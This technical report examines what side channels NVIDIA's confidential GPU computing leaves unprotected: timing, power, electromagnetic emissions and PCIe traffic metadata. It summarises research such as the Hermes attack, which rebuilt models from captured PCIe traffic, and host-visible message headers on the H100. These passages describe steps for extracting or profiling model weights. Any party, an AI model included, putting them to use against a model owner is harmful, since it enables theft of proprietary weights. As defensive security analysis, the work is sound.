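# Side-channel attacks outside NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing guarantees

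## How a confidential GPU works and what a side channel is

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). On an ordinary server, the administrator can read the GPU's memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that prevents this. NVIDIA brought it to GPUs in 2023 with the H100, a data-centre chip of its Hopper generation, and continued it in the next generation, Blackwell. A company can then run a program on someone else's GPU, and the owner should not be able to read the program or its data, even with the administrator's password and physical access to the machine.

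The data an AI developer most needs to protect is often its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Someone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers, and how they connect) has enough to run the model. In a developer post on confidential containers, NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk for model providers. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page, companies such as Dell Technologies and SpaceXAI already use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on other firms' premises.

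### From the confidential VM to the GPU's memory

The GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. The server needs a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, which create a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. The host here means the physical machine's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and its administrators, all of whom confidential computing treats as untrusted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes how the CPU gives each confidential VM its own temporary key and encrypts data before it goes to the memory chips. The weights sit in this VM before they go to the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the VM does not need to attack the GPU.

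The host then assigns a whole physical GPU to the VM. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* documents a set-up with eight RTX Pro 6000 cards. It lists both of NVIDIA's methods for dividing one GPU among customers as unsupported: MIG, which partitions the chip, and vGPU, which shares it through software. In that set-up, only the VM has an NVIDIA driver. Other customers may still be on the same server. An example H100 layout from NVIDIA has four GPUs in one machine: one with confidential computing off, one passed alone to a VM, and two in a multi-GPU arrangement.

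Once the VM is running, its driver and the GPU's firmware set up an encrypted session. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can hear (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The two sides derive further keys from this secret. The keys that Gu and colleagues list for an H100 total 44, with separate keys for commands, for error reports, and for each direction of each data-copying engine.

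The CPU blocks the GPU from accessing the VM's private memory, so the VM and GPU exchange data through a region of shared memory that NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts the data inside the VM and copies the ciphertext into the buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it internally, and results return the same way. Anyone on the host can read the bounce buffer but can't decipher its contents without the keys. The encryption (AES-GCM with a 256-bit key) uses a number that changes with every message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts, and it adds a tag that exposes tampering. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection itself instead of using a bounce buffer, if the CPU, firmware and driver support it.

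The weights are in plaintext inside the GPU because its arithmetic units compute on unencrypted numbers. NVIDIA sets aside part of the GPU's memory as a "compute protected region", which can take up around 90% of the total, according to an earlier version of the IBM and Ohio State study *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA does not encrypt this region on the H100, reasoning that the memory is in the same package as the processor and is out of reach of everyday physical tools. A hardware firewall protects the region instead.

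Gu and colleagues tested a neighbouring part of that firewall, which sits in front of the GPU's control registers. They read the whole 16-megabyte window through which a host normally reaches those registers. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with confidential computing off to 0.02% (1,042 fields) with it on. NVIDIA has published no full account of what those fields do, and the researchers asked it for one.

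Confidential mode slows the GPU only slightly because the GPU computes on plaintext. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of between 1.0% and 7.5% in a benchmark of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. These are the vendor's own measurements, but they fit the design, in which the extra work is in moving data and launching tasks. The same design leaves an opening for side-channel attacks. A confidential GPU does its arithmetic with the same circuits, at about the same speed, as a GPU with the mode off, so the arithmetic takes about as long and draws about as much power in both.

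### Attestation before the key

A model provider in another country can check whether these protections are on through attestation, a signed hardware report that identifies the device, firmware and mode that are running. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique private key in its fuses. At start-up, the GPU records cryptographic hashes of its firmware and settings. It signs a report of 64 such records with a second key, whose certificate the factory key has signed. A verifier follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's own, checks that NVIDIA has revoked none of them, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its driver and firmware releases.

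Protecting the weights depends mainly on the order of events. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider first encrypts the model and writes a policy stating which machines may have the key. The operator then starts the VM. A verifier issues a fresh random number, and software in the VM gathers evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the VM's contents, all tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old report. A key server releases the key only if the evidence matches the policy. The VM can then decrypt the weights and pass them, re-encrypted for the transfer, through the bounce buffer. The GPU accepts no computing tasks until attestation has succeeded.

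A valid report therefore establishes what the chip is and how it is configured. It contains nothing about the chip's physical surroundings, such as whether someone has attached a current probe to the server's power supply.

### The three modes

The untrusted host sets the GPU's confidential computing mode, which is one reason attestation is necessary. A change takes effect after the GPU resets. The GPU behaves like any other unless the mode is on, in which case all the protections are active and the hardware also disables the performance counters. These are registers that count events such as memory accesses. Programmers use them to find bottlenecks, but an attacker could use them to work out what a program is doing.

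DevTools mode lets programmers use the counters while they tune software for confidential use. NVIDIA's descriptions of it conflict. Its original post on the H100 described a partial mode "with security protections disabled". Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the mode keeps every encryption path and bounce buffer in place and removes only the block on the counters. The catalogue page for NVIDIA's mode-management software, updated in September 2026, describes it the same way. This later account is probably accurate. A weight owner doesn't need to know which account is right, because the attestation report shows DevTools mode and the release policy can reject it.

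NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* also lists a "ppcie" (Protected PCIe) setting for VMs that use several Hopper GPUs together. This setting encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs, which Blackwell also encrypts.

### Side channels, and three things that resemble them

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation from which an observer can infer secrets that the computation was not meant to reveal. Gu and colleagues found a small one when they logged 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Someone who can time the messages could therefore tell a large transfer from a small one without decrypting anything. The researchers did not use this timing difference to recover a secret,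 but they recommended that NVIDIA hide it.

A covert channel can use the same physical effect as a side channel, but it requires a cooperating program inside the protected area. For example, an attacker might slip a doctored software library into the VM. The library makes a large transfer to signal a 1 and a small transfer to signal a 0, and a partner on the host times the transfers to recover the bits. Given enough time, the library could send all the weights this way. An observer using a side channel gets only what an honest program leaks unintentionally, which may have nothing to do with the weights. A bit rate measured between two cooperating programs therefore doesn't show how fast an honest model would leak.

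An engineer can place a PCIe analyser, a common piece of test equipment, between the server and the GPU and record everything that crosses the connector. Encryption prevents the engineer from reading the data, but the engineer can still record when each message passed and how long it was, which makes the analyser a tool for observing a side channel.

Fault injection is an active attack. The attacker disturbs the chip while it checks the signature on its firmware, for instance by briefly lowering its supply voltage. If the disturbance makes the check pass when it should fail, the chip starts modified firmware. NVIDIA says it added countermeasures against fault injection in the generations before Hopper.

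NVIDIA's use of the term "side channel" can mislead. The "Side-Channel Attacks" passage in the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mostly concerns the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which technicians administer a server remotely. This administrative access has little to do with timing or power, and NVIDIA can lock it and says it has. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, by contrast, lists side channels among the things that its reference design does not protect against. The model developer Cohere's *Security Model* similarly lists "timing, cache, or other microarchitectural leaks" as a remaining risk for its own confidential service.

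### Weights, architecture and prompts

The harm a side channel does depends on what it leaks. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, separates the confidentiality of the data from that of the model. For side channels, it also helps to separate the model's weights from its architecture. An attacker who steals the weights and knows the architecture has a working copy of the model, while one who learns only the architecture still has to train it. Leaking users' prompts and the model's answers harms the users but reveals nothing about the weights. A single measurement can help an attacker learn one of these secrets and be useless for the others. For example, longer answers take more time, so an attacker who times an answer learns something about the conversation.

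The arithmetic of a single layer shows how far timing gets an observer with the other two. In a dense layer every input connects to every output, and each connection has one weight. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the GPU performs one multiplication and one addition per weight:

- 8,192 inputs × 8,192 outputs ≈ 67 million weights, or about 134 million operations
- 8,192 inputs × 28,672 outputs ≈ 235 million weights, or about 470 million operations

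The larger layer needs 3.5 times the work. When a GPU handles one token at a time, it usually spends longer fetching weights from memory than multiplying them, but the ratio holds because fetching time also grows with the number of weights. At two bytes per weight, the layers take up about 134 and 470 megabytes, so reading them at an assumed 3 terabytes per second takes roughly 45 and 157 microseconds. A fixed start-up time of 10 microseconds per layer would lower the observed ratio to about 3.0, and an observer would have to correct for it. Anyone who can time the layers separately could still easily see the difference.

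If every weight in the larger layer were replaced with a random number, the GPU would still fetch 470 megabytes and perform 470 million operations, so the layer would take the same time. An observer who measures only time therefore cannot distinguish trained weights from random ones, and repeating the measurement only improves the estimate of the layer's size. Timing alone does not determine the layer's shape either. A layer of 16,384 by 14,336 has exactly as many weights as one of 8,192 by 28,672, so the observer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which shape is customary in published models.

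The time a dense layer takes to run does not depend on the values being multiplied. Software that skips weights equal to zero would run faster when more weights are zero, so its timing would depend slightly on the weights. Power use also varies with the values, because the current a chip draws depends partly on how many of its circuits switch between 0 and 1, which changes with the numbers it is multiplying.

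## What NVIDIA promises and what it leaves out

NVIDIA has described the limits of GPU confidential computing differently across several documents since 2023. The two most detailed are white papers. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, July 2023) introduced the feature, and Nertney and Mandakolathur updated the text for Blackwell in August 2025. Both papers divide threats into the same two lists.

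NVIDIA counts five kinds of attack as in scope, meaning that it designed the confidential mode to resist them:

- software attacks, such as a host program that tries to read the GPU's memory
- basic physical attacks
- software rollback, in which the attacker installs an older version with a known flaw
- attacks on the cryptography
- data rollback and replay, in which the attacker resends a message that was valid earlier

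NVIDIA counts two threats as out of scope: sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Side channels are on neither the in-scope list nor the out-of-scope list. The text of the threat sections does not mention power draw, electromagnetic emissions, or the timing and volume of traffic.

Much therefore depends on what "basic" and "sophisticated" mean, but neither paper defines them. The closest thing to a definition is one of NVIDIA's design goals, that an interposer on the PCIe connection or on the server's DDR memory must not leak data or code. An interposer is a device inserted into a connection to record or alter what passes over it. An operator with a PCIe analyser is therefore a basic attacker. The text gives no example of a sophisticated attacker.

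NVIDIA's exclusion of denial of service, such as a hostile host disconnecting the VM's network or cutting the GPU's power, matters less to a weight owner. The hypervisor cannot read the session keys, and the keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets, so cutting the power stops the model without exposing it. The operator could still use restarts to record the same weights loading many times, but each restart would need a new key release, which the provider can count.

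The two papers differ on NVLink. Nertney's 2023 example of an attacker tapping a connection covered both PCIe and NVLink, while the 2025 version mentions only PCIe. The 2025 paper also states that Protected PCIe leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, yet it keeps the sentence "Any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted." The two statements can't both be true of a Hopper server in that mode, and the more specific one is safer to rely on. NVIDIA had planned otherwise. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) showed Hopper GPUs encrypting the data they copied to each other over NVLink.

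Neither paper covers the newest hardware. NVIDIA now advertises a third generation of confidential computing on its Rubin architecture.

### What NVIDIA files under "Side-Channel Attacks"

Both white papers put their "Side-Channel Attacks" passage in the part on integrity, which concerns unauthorised changes to data, although a side channel threatens confidentiality. The passage covers the baseboard management controller and the debug port, and a short passage on performance counters follows it.

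A technician who logs in to the management controller can see the server's screen, update firmware, read temperatures and control the power. On an ordinary GPU, the technician can also read the performance counters. In 2023, Nertney called this path a "sideband", an engineering term for a management connection that runs beside the main one. The 2025 paper repeats the sentence with "side channel" in place of "sideband", so a passage about administrators' access looks like a statement about side channels in the researchers' sense.

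In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPU blocks every management path that could reach a customer's data and limits the others to anonymous information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging chips, which could otherwise give a technician the model weights directly. Neither paper lists which readings count as card health, but temperature and power draw are common ones, so the operator may still have a rough record of how hard the GPU is working.

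Only the passage on performance counters uses "side-channel attack" the way researchers do. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud also say that NVIDIA turns the counters off to protect against side-channel attacks.

All three measures stop the GPU from reporting data about itself, but they don't affect what an outsider can measure with a clock, a current probe or an antenna.

### The threat table of March 2023

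NVIDIA was more specific before the product came out. Nertney (2023), in *The Developer’s View to Secure an Application and Data on NVIDIA H100*, a talk at the company's GTC conference, showed a table of threats with a tick or a cross against each. These are the rows that bear on side channels:

| Threat | Mitigated? |
|---|---|
| Side channels through the GPU's caches or memory | Yes |
| Side channels through the TLB, a small store of recent address translations | Yes |
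| Performance counters | Yes |
| "Hypothetical physical attacks" that read data: physical side channels, DPA, EM, HBM interposer | No |
| Hardware side channels, such as DPA, that extract the device's permanent keys | Yes |
| Hardware side channels, such as DPA, that extract a customer's session key | No |

In differential power analysis (DPA), the attacker records a chip's power draw during many encryptions, guesses a small part of the key, and checks statistically whether the guess explains the variations in the recordings. Electromagnetic (EM) measurement works similarly but uses an antenna. HBM, the GPU's own memory, holds the weights in plaintext, so an interposer there would record the weights themselves.

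NVIDIA has therefore said at least once that it does not protect against power and electromagnetic measurement. The talk took place four months before the July white paper, and a copy of the slides is on a personal website, so a buyer should ask NVIDIA to confirm the table before relying on it. Judging by the talk, "sophisticated physical attacks" in the white papers probably includes power and electromagnetic measurement. In the talk, NVIDIA distinguishes attacks "with everyday tools" from "hypothetical" ones, much as it distinguishes basic from sophisticated attacks in the papers. Each white paper also has a figure on threats and mitigations that uses the table's four categories: confidentiality, integrity, availability and general. Anyone relying on the papers should read the figure along with the lists.

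The last two rows of the table matter most for weights. An attacker who extracted the permanent device key could impersonate a genuine GPU during attestation, and NVIDIA marks that threat as mitigated. A session key protects the weights on their way to the GPU. A 256-bit session key is 32 bytes long, while a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes. An attacker who recorded the encrypted transfer and then extracted its session key could decrypt all the weights encrypted with that key, without measuring any of the model's arithmetic.

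The cross against session keys in Nertney's table means that they lack a defence, not that anyone has extracted a session key. An attacker would also have to find the right key among the 44 that Gu and colleagues list for an H100. The table gives no reason for treating session keys differently from the GPU's permanent key, but speed is a plausible one. The GPU rarely uses its permanent key, whereas its encryption engines have to keep up with the PCIe connection, and defences against power analysis would make them slower or larger.

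### What the 2026 documents exclude

The broadest exclusion is in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*. It belongs to a reference architecture for running proprietary models on a customer's own machines, which NVIDIA last updated on 1 June 2026. The list of things the design does not protect against includes:

- a malicious VM image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the VM
- an application that logs its users' data
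- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system
- side channels
- physical attack

NVIDIA excludes denial of service separately. This list doesn't use the words "basic" and "sophisticated", so it excludes all physical attacks, including those that NVIDIA promises to resist in its white papers. The words may be missing only because the text is shorter, since the hardware still encrypts PCIe traffic. But a provider who relies on this document alone has no promise of protection against an operator with a PCIe analyser.

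The protection NVIDIA promises is also narrow. NVIDIA writes that people with privileged access to the infrastructure should not see weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". That phrase covers reading the GPU's memory from the hypervisor, but not clamping a current probe to a power cable.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, from the same reference architecture, has a stricter rule that any component with access to plaintext weights, prompts or "request metadata" must be inside the attested boundary. The operator's host is outside that boundary, but it relays the encrypted traffic and can see the size and time of each transfer. If those count as request metadata, the host breaks the rule.

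Two other recent NVIDIA documents leave the subject out. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists four unprotected areas: flaws in applications, attacks on availability, enclaves without hardware protection, and the security of networks and storage. It mentions neither side channels nor physical attacks. *Limitations and Open Questions*, from the Kubernetes version of the reference architecture, covers only software configuration (Kubernetes is a system for managing containers). However, *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, which describes software for training a model across several organisations, calls these protections "not infallible" and warns that physical access to a machine can lead to data theft.

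NVIDIA does not name side channels on its documentation hub, but it describes a deployment that would reduce some of them. An AI developer can rent a whole machine and control the host software itself. The developer then trusts its own host administrators. The building's owner has no hypervisor from which to time messages, but still controls the power supply and the room.

### A verdict on each channel

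None of these documents excludes all four channels by name. NVIDIA's position on each has to be pieced together:

| Channel | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Partly mitigated, and not excluded by name | Nertney's table marks cache, memory and TLB side channels as mitigated. The 2026 exclusion of "side channels" covers the rest as a class. |
| Power draw | Named as not mitigated in 2023 | "DPA" in the threat table. Probably also covered by "sophisticated physical attacks" in the white papers. |
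| Electromagnetic emissions | Named as not mitigated in 2023 | "EM" in the threat table. Probably also covered by "sophisticated physical attacks". |
| Traffic patterns on links | Not mentioned | NVIDIA promises to protect the contents of PCIe traffic and, on Blackwell, of NVLink traffic. Only the general exclusion of "side channels" covers the size and timing of messages. |

Protection against timing attacks depends on where the attacker measures from. Cache attacks usually require the attacker's program to run on the same GPU as the victim's. Assigning a whole GPU to one VM prevents this, which may be all that the ticks in the table mean. NVIDIA also planned to split confidential GPUs among customers, and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud mention extra hardware protection between the partitions. Neither measure stops the host from timing messages outside the GPU, as Gu and colleagues did.

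The exclusion of "sophisticated physical attacks" also doesn't clearly cover every attack that measures power. The phrase suggests someone with a probe beside the machine, but an operator may be able to read the GPU's power draw through management software, without touching the hardware or breaking into the system. Only the 2026 exclusion of "side channels" clearly covers this.

### How other organisations draw the line

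NVIDIA's categories closely follow those of the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose charter NVIDIA cites for its design goals. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the consortium also puts basic physical attacks in scope and sophisticated ones out of scope. Its examples of basic attacks are monitoring a bus and plugging a device into a PCIe port. Sophisticated attacks need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping a chip open or probing it under an electron microscope.

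Power and electromagnetic measurements fit neither description well. A current probe on a cable does not tap a data bus or require opening the chip. It may need long access, but an operator already has that. The consortium's examples therefore leave unclear which category such a probe belongs to, and NVIDIA's white papers have the same ambiguity.

AMD is more explicit about its CPUs. Its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP states that the hardware does not specifically prevent cache attacks such as Prime+Probe, in which an attacker fills a shared cache and then checks which entries the victim has displaced. AMD advises programmers to write sensitive code so that its behaviour does not reveal secrets. It also excludes fingerprinting from SEV-SNP's protections. In fingerprinting, the host works out what a VM is running from its memory accesses or performance counters.

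NVIDIA aims to protect against interposers on DDR memory, but the CPU encrypts that memory, so this protection depends on Intel or AMD. When researchers reported DDR interposer attacks in 2025, both companies replied that such attacks were outside the scope of their protections. The weights pass through the confidential VM before they reach the GPU, so a provider should plan around the CPU maker's narrower scope.

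Cohere mentions timing and cache leaks, which is more informative than "side channels" alone because a customer can ask what the company does about each.

### Whether the exclusions are reasonable

The main argument for the exclusions is cost. A standard defence against power analysis is masking, which splits each secret number into random shares so that the power draw of any one share reveals nothing about the number. Suppose a GPU split each weight *w* into *w₁ + w₂* and each input *x* into *x₁ + x₂*. It would then have to compute four products in place of one:

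*wx = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂*

Splitting only the weights would still double the number of multiplications. If arithmetic were the bottleneck, the GPU would lose between half and three-quarters of its speed, whereas NVIDIA reports a loss of 1.0% to 7.5% for confidential mode today. Few customers would accept such a slowdown to stop an attack they consider unlikely.

Masking would also cover only one kind of leak, and would not hide how long a layer takes or how much data crosses a link. Making every message the same size would hide the sizes but not the power draw. Metal shielding weakens radio emissions, but it doesn't help when the attacker controls the power supply. Each channel needs its own defence, and some of these defences have to be built into the data centre. Attestation does not cover the data centre itself, so customers could not check a promise from NVIDIA about it.

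These are good reasons to exclude side channels, but they do not justify leaving the exclusion out of some documents. Readers can easily assume they are protected against attacks that a document doesn't mention, and some of NVIDIA's wording encourages this. NVIDIA writes "The model is secure" in the *Conclusion* to its 2026 reference architecture, although that document's threat section excludes side channels and physical attacks. In *What Is Confidential Computing?*, NVIDIA describes the technology as "closing the last gap in enterprise data security". NVIDIA's original post on the H100 lists side-channel and physical attacks as risks of ordinary virtual machines, then presents confidential computing as a solution for processing data securely.

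NAND Research (2024), an analyst firm that advises buyers, overstated the protection when it wrote in a note on the H100 that confidential computing "helps mitigate various vulnerabilities, including side-channel attacks". The GPU does disable its performance counters, but buyers would not learn from this statement that power and electromagnetic measurement remain possible. One analyst's note doesn't show how common the misunderstanding is.

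The exclusions also matter more when a model runs on the customer's premises, as in the 2026 reference architecture. In a large cloud data centre, a technician who wanted to attach a probe would have to get past the operator's guards and cameras. On its own premises, a customer who wanted to copy the weights might own the room and could take measurements for months without anyone noticing. The provider's protection against that customer then depends on stopping attacks that NVIDIA excludes from its threat model.

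NVIDIA could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing an updated version of the 2023 table for each GPU generation, with separate rows for timing, power, emissions and link traffic. Until then, a provider can ask NVIDIA for written answers on all four before releasing a key.

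## What the host can still observe when the traffic is encrypted

The operator of a confidential GPU can see the size and timing of each PCIe message, even though the operator cannot read the traffic. How much this reveals depends on who is watching and on which parts of each message the driver and the GPU encrypt.

### Who can observe a confidential GPU

An assessor has to consider four observers:

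| Observer | What they can measure |
|---|---|
| Host administrator | All memory that the VM shares with the GPU, the time and length of each message in it, the few GPU registers that remain open, the server's management readings, and the VM's use of the CPU's caches |
| Co-tenant on another GPU in the same server | The speed of their own program, which may drop when the victim's traffic competes for the same memory or link |
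| Person with physical access | The time and length of packets on the PCIe connection, power draw, and electromagnetic emissions |
| Remote user of the model | Their own prompts and answers, and how long each answer takes |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) names the first three as threats and concludes that the operator can run the workload "without being able to read or alter it". This conclusion covers the workload's contents but doesn't address what the operator can learn from timing and size.

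A co-tenant on the same GPU would be able to observe a workload much more closely than the host, but an attacker may not be able to become one. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of confidential H100s on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, describes a failed attempt to partition a GPU with MIG. The firm could not tell whether the cloud provider, the hardware or the driver prevented it.

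One party can fill several of these roles. A bank that runs a developer's model in its own data centre, for example, administers the host, has physical access to it and uses the model. It can send a prompt of known length, watch the traffic while the model answers, and repeat this thousands of times. An outsider who has broken into the host sees the same traffic but has to guess what the model is working on.

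### The Hermes attack on unencrypted traffic

Before confidential GPUs, an operator with a PCIe analyser could copy a whole model. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020; USENIX Security 2021) showed this on three consumer NVIDIA cards. The attacker in the paper is a customer who has bought a machine with someone else's model inside it. The attack could work even if the host and the GPU were each well protected, because the connection between them was unprotected.

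The researchers prepared by running models they already knew. Each type of layer uses its own small GPU programs, called kernels, so they could list the kernels for each type. They also worked out the undocumented format of the commands that copy data to the GPU and launch kernels.

They then ran the victim model on a single image and recorded the traffic. For a small digit-recognition model, this produced about 1.08 million data packets, of which only about 2% were useful. The reconstruction had four steps:

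1. Put the packets back in order, using the identifiers in their headers.
2. Pick out the commands that copy data or launch kernels.
3. Look up each kernel to find the type of layer, and follow the memory addresses from one kernel's output to the next one's input to see how the layers connect.
4. Trace the address each kernel reads from back to the command that copied the weights there, and take the weights from that command.

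Zhu and colleagues rebuilt three image-recognition models this way, each in 5 to 17 minutes. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images. The largest had 15 million parameters. A language model with 70 billion would be about 4,700 times larger, so an attacker would need to record far more traffic, but the principle would be the same.

Encryption blocks the second step. The packet headers stay readable when the VM encrypts data in software, so an attacker can still record and sort the packets. But the attacker can't distinguish a copy command from a launch command, recognise a kernel, or read an address or a weight, and the remaining steps depend on all of these. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the encryption on a confidential H100 covers all command buffers, kernels and data transfers that cross PCIe.

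### What Gu and colleagues found on an H100

Gu and colleagues examined how complete that encryption is. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs, and assigned one to a confidential VM. They controlled both the VM and the host, so they could compare what the driver did with what a hostile administrator would see.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver and of the driver for unified memory, a feature that lets the CPU and GPU use one set of memory addresses, so the researchers added code to both drivers to log their operations. CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which AI programs use the GPU, is closed source, so they replaced the encryption library it calls with a modified version that logged each call. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor.

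They identified six paths between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The driver's requests and the GPU's replies | Plaintext headers with queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes |
| Memory transfers with the control processor | Small blocks of driver data | Possibly the size of a transfer, from how long it takes |
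| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new report |
| Unified memory | Instructions for managing memory | The queue pointers and completion signals of one channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Instructions to erase freed memory | The instructions and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, kernels and their settings | Unknown |

**Message metadata.** The driver and the control processor exchange messages through two queues in shared memory. They encrypt each message's body but not its header. A table of the queues' addresses is also in plaintext, and the host can find it because its first entry is the table's own address. The host can then see which message is active. When a message takes up more than one place in the queue, the host can infer the type of command from the number of places "with high accuracy", according to the researchers,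 who give no figure. These commands set up and manage the GPU, so they reveal what the driver is doing but not the model's arithmetic.

**Timing.** On the second path, transfers of 4,096 bytes took longer than transfers of 256 bytes or fewer. None of the 4,394 logged transfers was larger than 4,096 bytes, so together they carried at most 18 megabytes, which is too little to include the weights of a large model. The researchers controlled the VM and timed the transfers by intercepting them. A hostile host would have to time them by watching the queue, and the study does not show how clear the difference would be from there.

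**Command queues and semaphores.** A semaphore is a value in memory that one side changes to tell the other that a task has finished. At start-up, the driver uses a channel to a security processor on the GPU to set up 16 pairs of protected channels, which then launch the unified-memory work. The protected channels keep their queues inside the GPU and encrypt their semaphores. The start-up channel keeps its queues outside the GPU, and its semaphores are in plaintext because the security processor can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it.

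The same processor erases freed memory. The driver signs the erase instructions so the host can't change them, but it doesn't encrypt them. Gu and colleagues note that this lets the host observe the erasing. Each instruction has to specify how much memory to clear, so a host could probably estimate a model's size by adding up the amounts when a VM unloads the model.

The host can read and alter the plaintext pointers. In the July 2025 preprint, Gu and colleagues classed tampering with the start-up channel as denial of service, because the GPU still rejects any instruction without a valid signature. In the 2026 version, they call it a partial loss of integrity. The change matters because NVIDIA's guarantees cover integrity but exclude denial of service. The researchers did not use this tampering to extract data in either version.

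The weights travel on the CUDA path, the only one the researchers could not follow. They saw the CUDA driver collect keys for encrypting data in each direction and infer that it encrypts weights and kernels before they leave the VM, though they label this "speculation". CENSUS found the same set of 44 active keys on an Intel-based machine, including separate keys for user data on each copy engine. The weights are therefore probably encrypted, but this evidence doesn't show that every command and setting is. A provider with access to a test host could check whether the weights are encrypted by loading a dummy model filled with a known pattern and searching the shared memory for it.

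Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended encrypting the headers. Neither version of their paper nor the slides they presented at the MLSys conference in 2026 contain a reply from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues tested driver versions 550 and 570, so a provider using a later version should ask NVIDIA which of the exposures remain.

Encrypting the PCIe connection would remove some of what the host can observe. The GPU could then access the VM's private memory directly, so the two would no longer need to keep their queues in memory the host can read. Someone with an analyser could still see packets pass. This option is not yet in general use. Hopper and Blackwell both still rely on bounce buffers, according to the driver 590 release notes cited by Gu and colleagues. Linux gained its first support for PCIe encryption in February 2026.

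### What a 140-gigabyte transfer reveals

Encrypting data with AES-GCM does not change its length, apart from a short tag on each message. Suppose a host counts 140 gigabytes going to the GPU shortly after the VM receives its key. The number of parameters is the number of bytes divided by the bytes per parameter:

- at 2 bytes each, 70 billion parameters
- at 1 byte each, 140 billion parameters
- at half a byte each, 280 billion parameters

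Developers use all three formats, so the transfer size narrows down the parameter count but does not determine it. The total also includes data other than weights, such as kernels and the scaling factors that compressed models need. If these made up 3% of the transfer, the first estimate would fall from 70 billion to about 68 billion.

The host cannot easily tell which format a model uses by timing it. Suppose one GPU holds the whole model in memory and reads it at 3 terabytes per second. Generating one token at a time then takes about 47 milliseconds per token in every format, because the GPU reads the same 140 gigabytes for each token. The time to process a long prompt depends more on arithmetic. A model with 140 billion 1-byte parameters needs twice as many operations as one with 70 billion 2-byte parameters, but recent data-centre GPUs also do 1-byte arithmetic about twice as fast, so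 the two models take about the same time.

The host could also use timing to guess whether a model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. If a model with 140 gigabytes of weights produced a token every 10 milliseconds, the GPU could have read at most 30 gigabytes of them per token, which would suggest a mixture of experts. The host couldn't be certain, because software that drafts several tokens at once could produce the same speed.

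An exact byte count is more informative than a rounded one. If a developer has fine-tuned a public model, the host may be able to identify the architecture by matching the count to that model's published size, but it would still not have the developer's changes to the weights.

The sizes of individual transfers could reveal more than their total size. For example, if a program copies each weight matrix separately, the host might see a repeating series of 134-megabyte and 470-megabyte transfers, and the number of repeats would suggest the number of layers. This works only if the boundaries between matrices are still visible after the CUDA driver splits the data for the bounce buffer, which is hard to confirm because the driver is closed-source.

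Hiding the total size may achieve little, because an operator that stores the encrypted model file can read its size from the disk.

### What swapping layers adds

A model that fits in the GPU's memory crosses the PCIe connection once. After that, the host sees much smaller encrypted messages, such as prompts, commands and results. If the GPU returns a result after every token, the host could count the tokens in an answer. Timing individual layers would be harder, because the CPU usually queues work well before the GPU starts on it.

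If a model is too large for the GPU's memory, some of its layers can stay in the VM's memory and be copied to the GPU when they are needed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, of which about 72 can be in the protected region. With a 140-gigabyte model, at least 68 gigabytes would have to stay in the VM's memory and cross the connection again for every token (or every batch of tokens that the GPU processes together). The host could then see the same series of transfers repeat. The transfer sizes would suggest the sizes of the swapped layers, the number of transfers in a series would suggest how many layers there are, and the number of series would show how many tokens the model had generated. Encryption would still hide the values of the weights.

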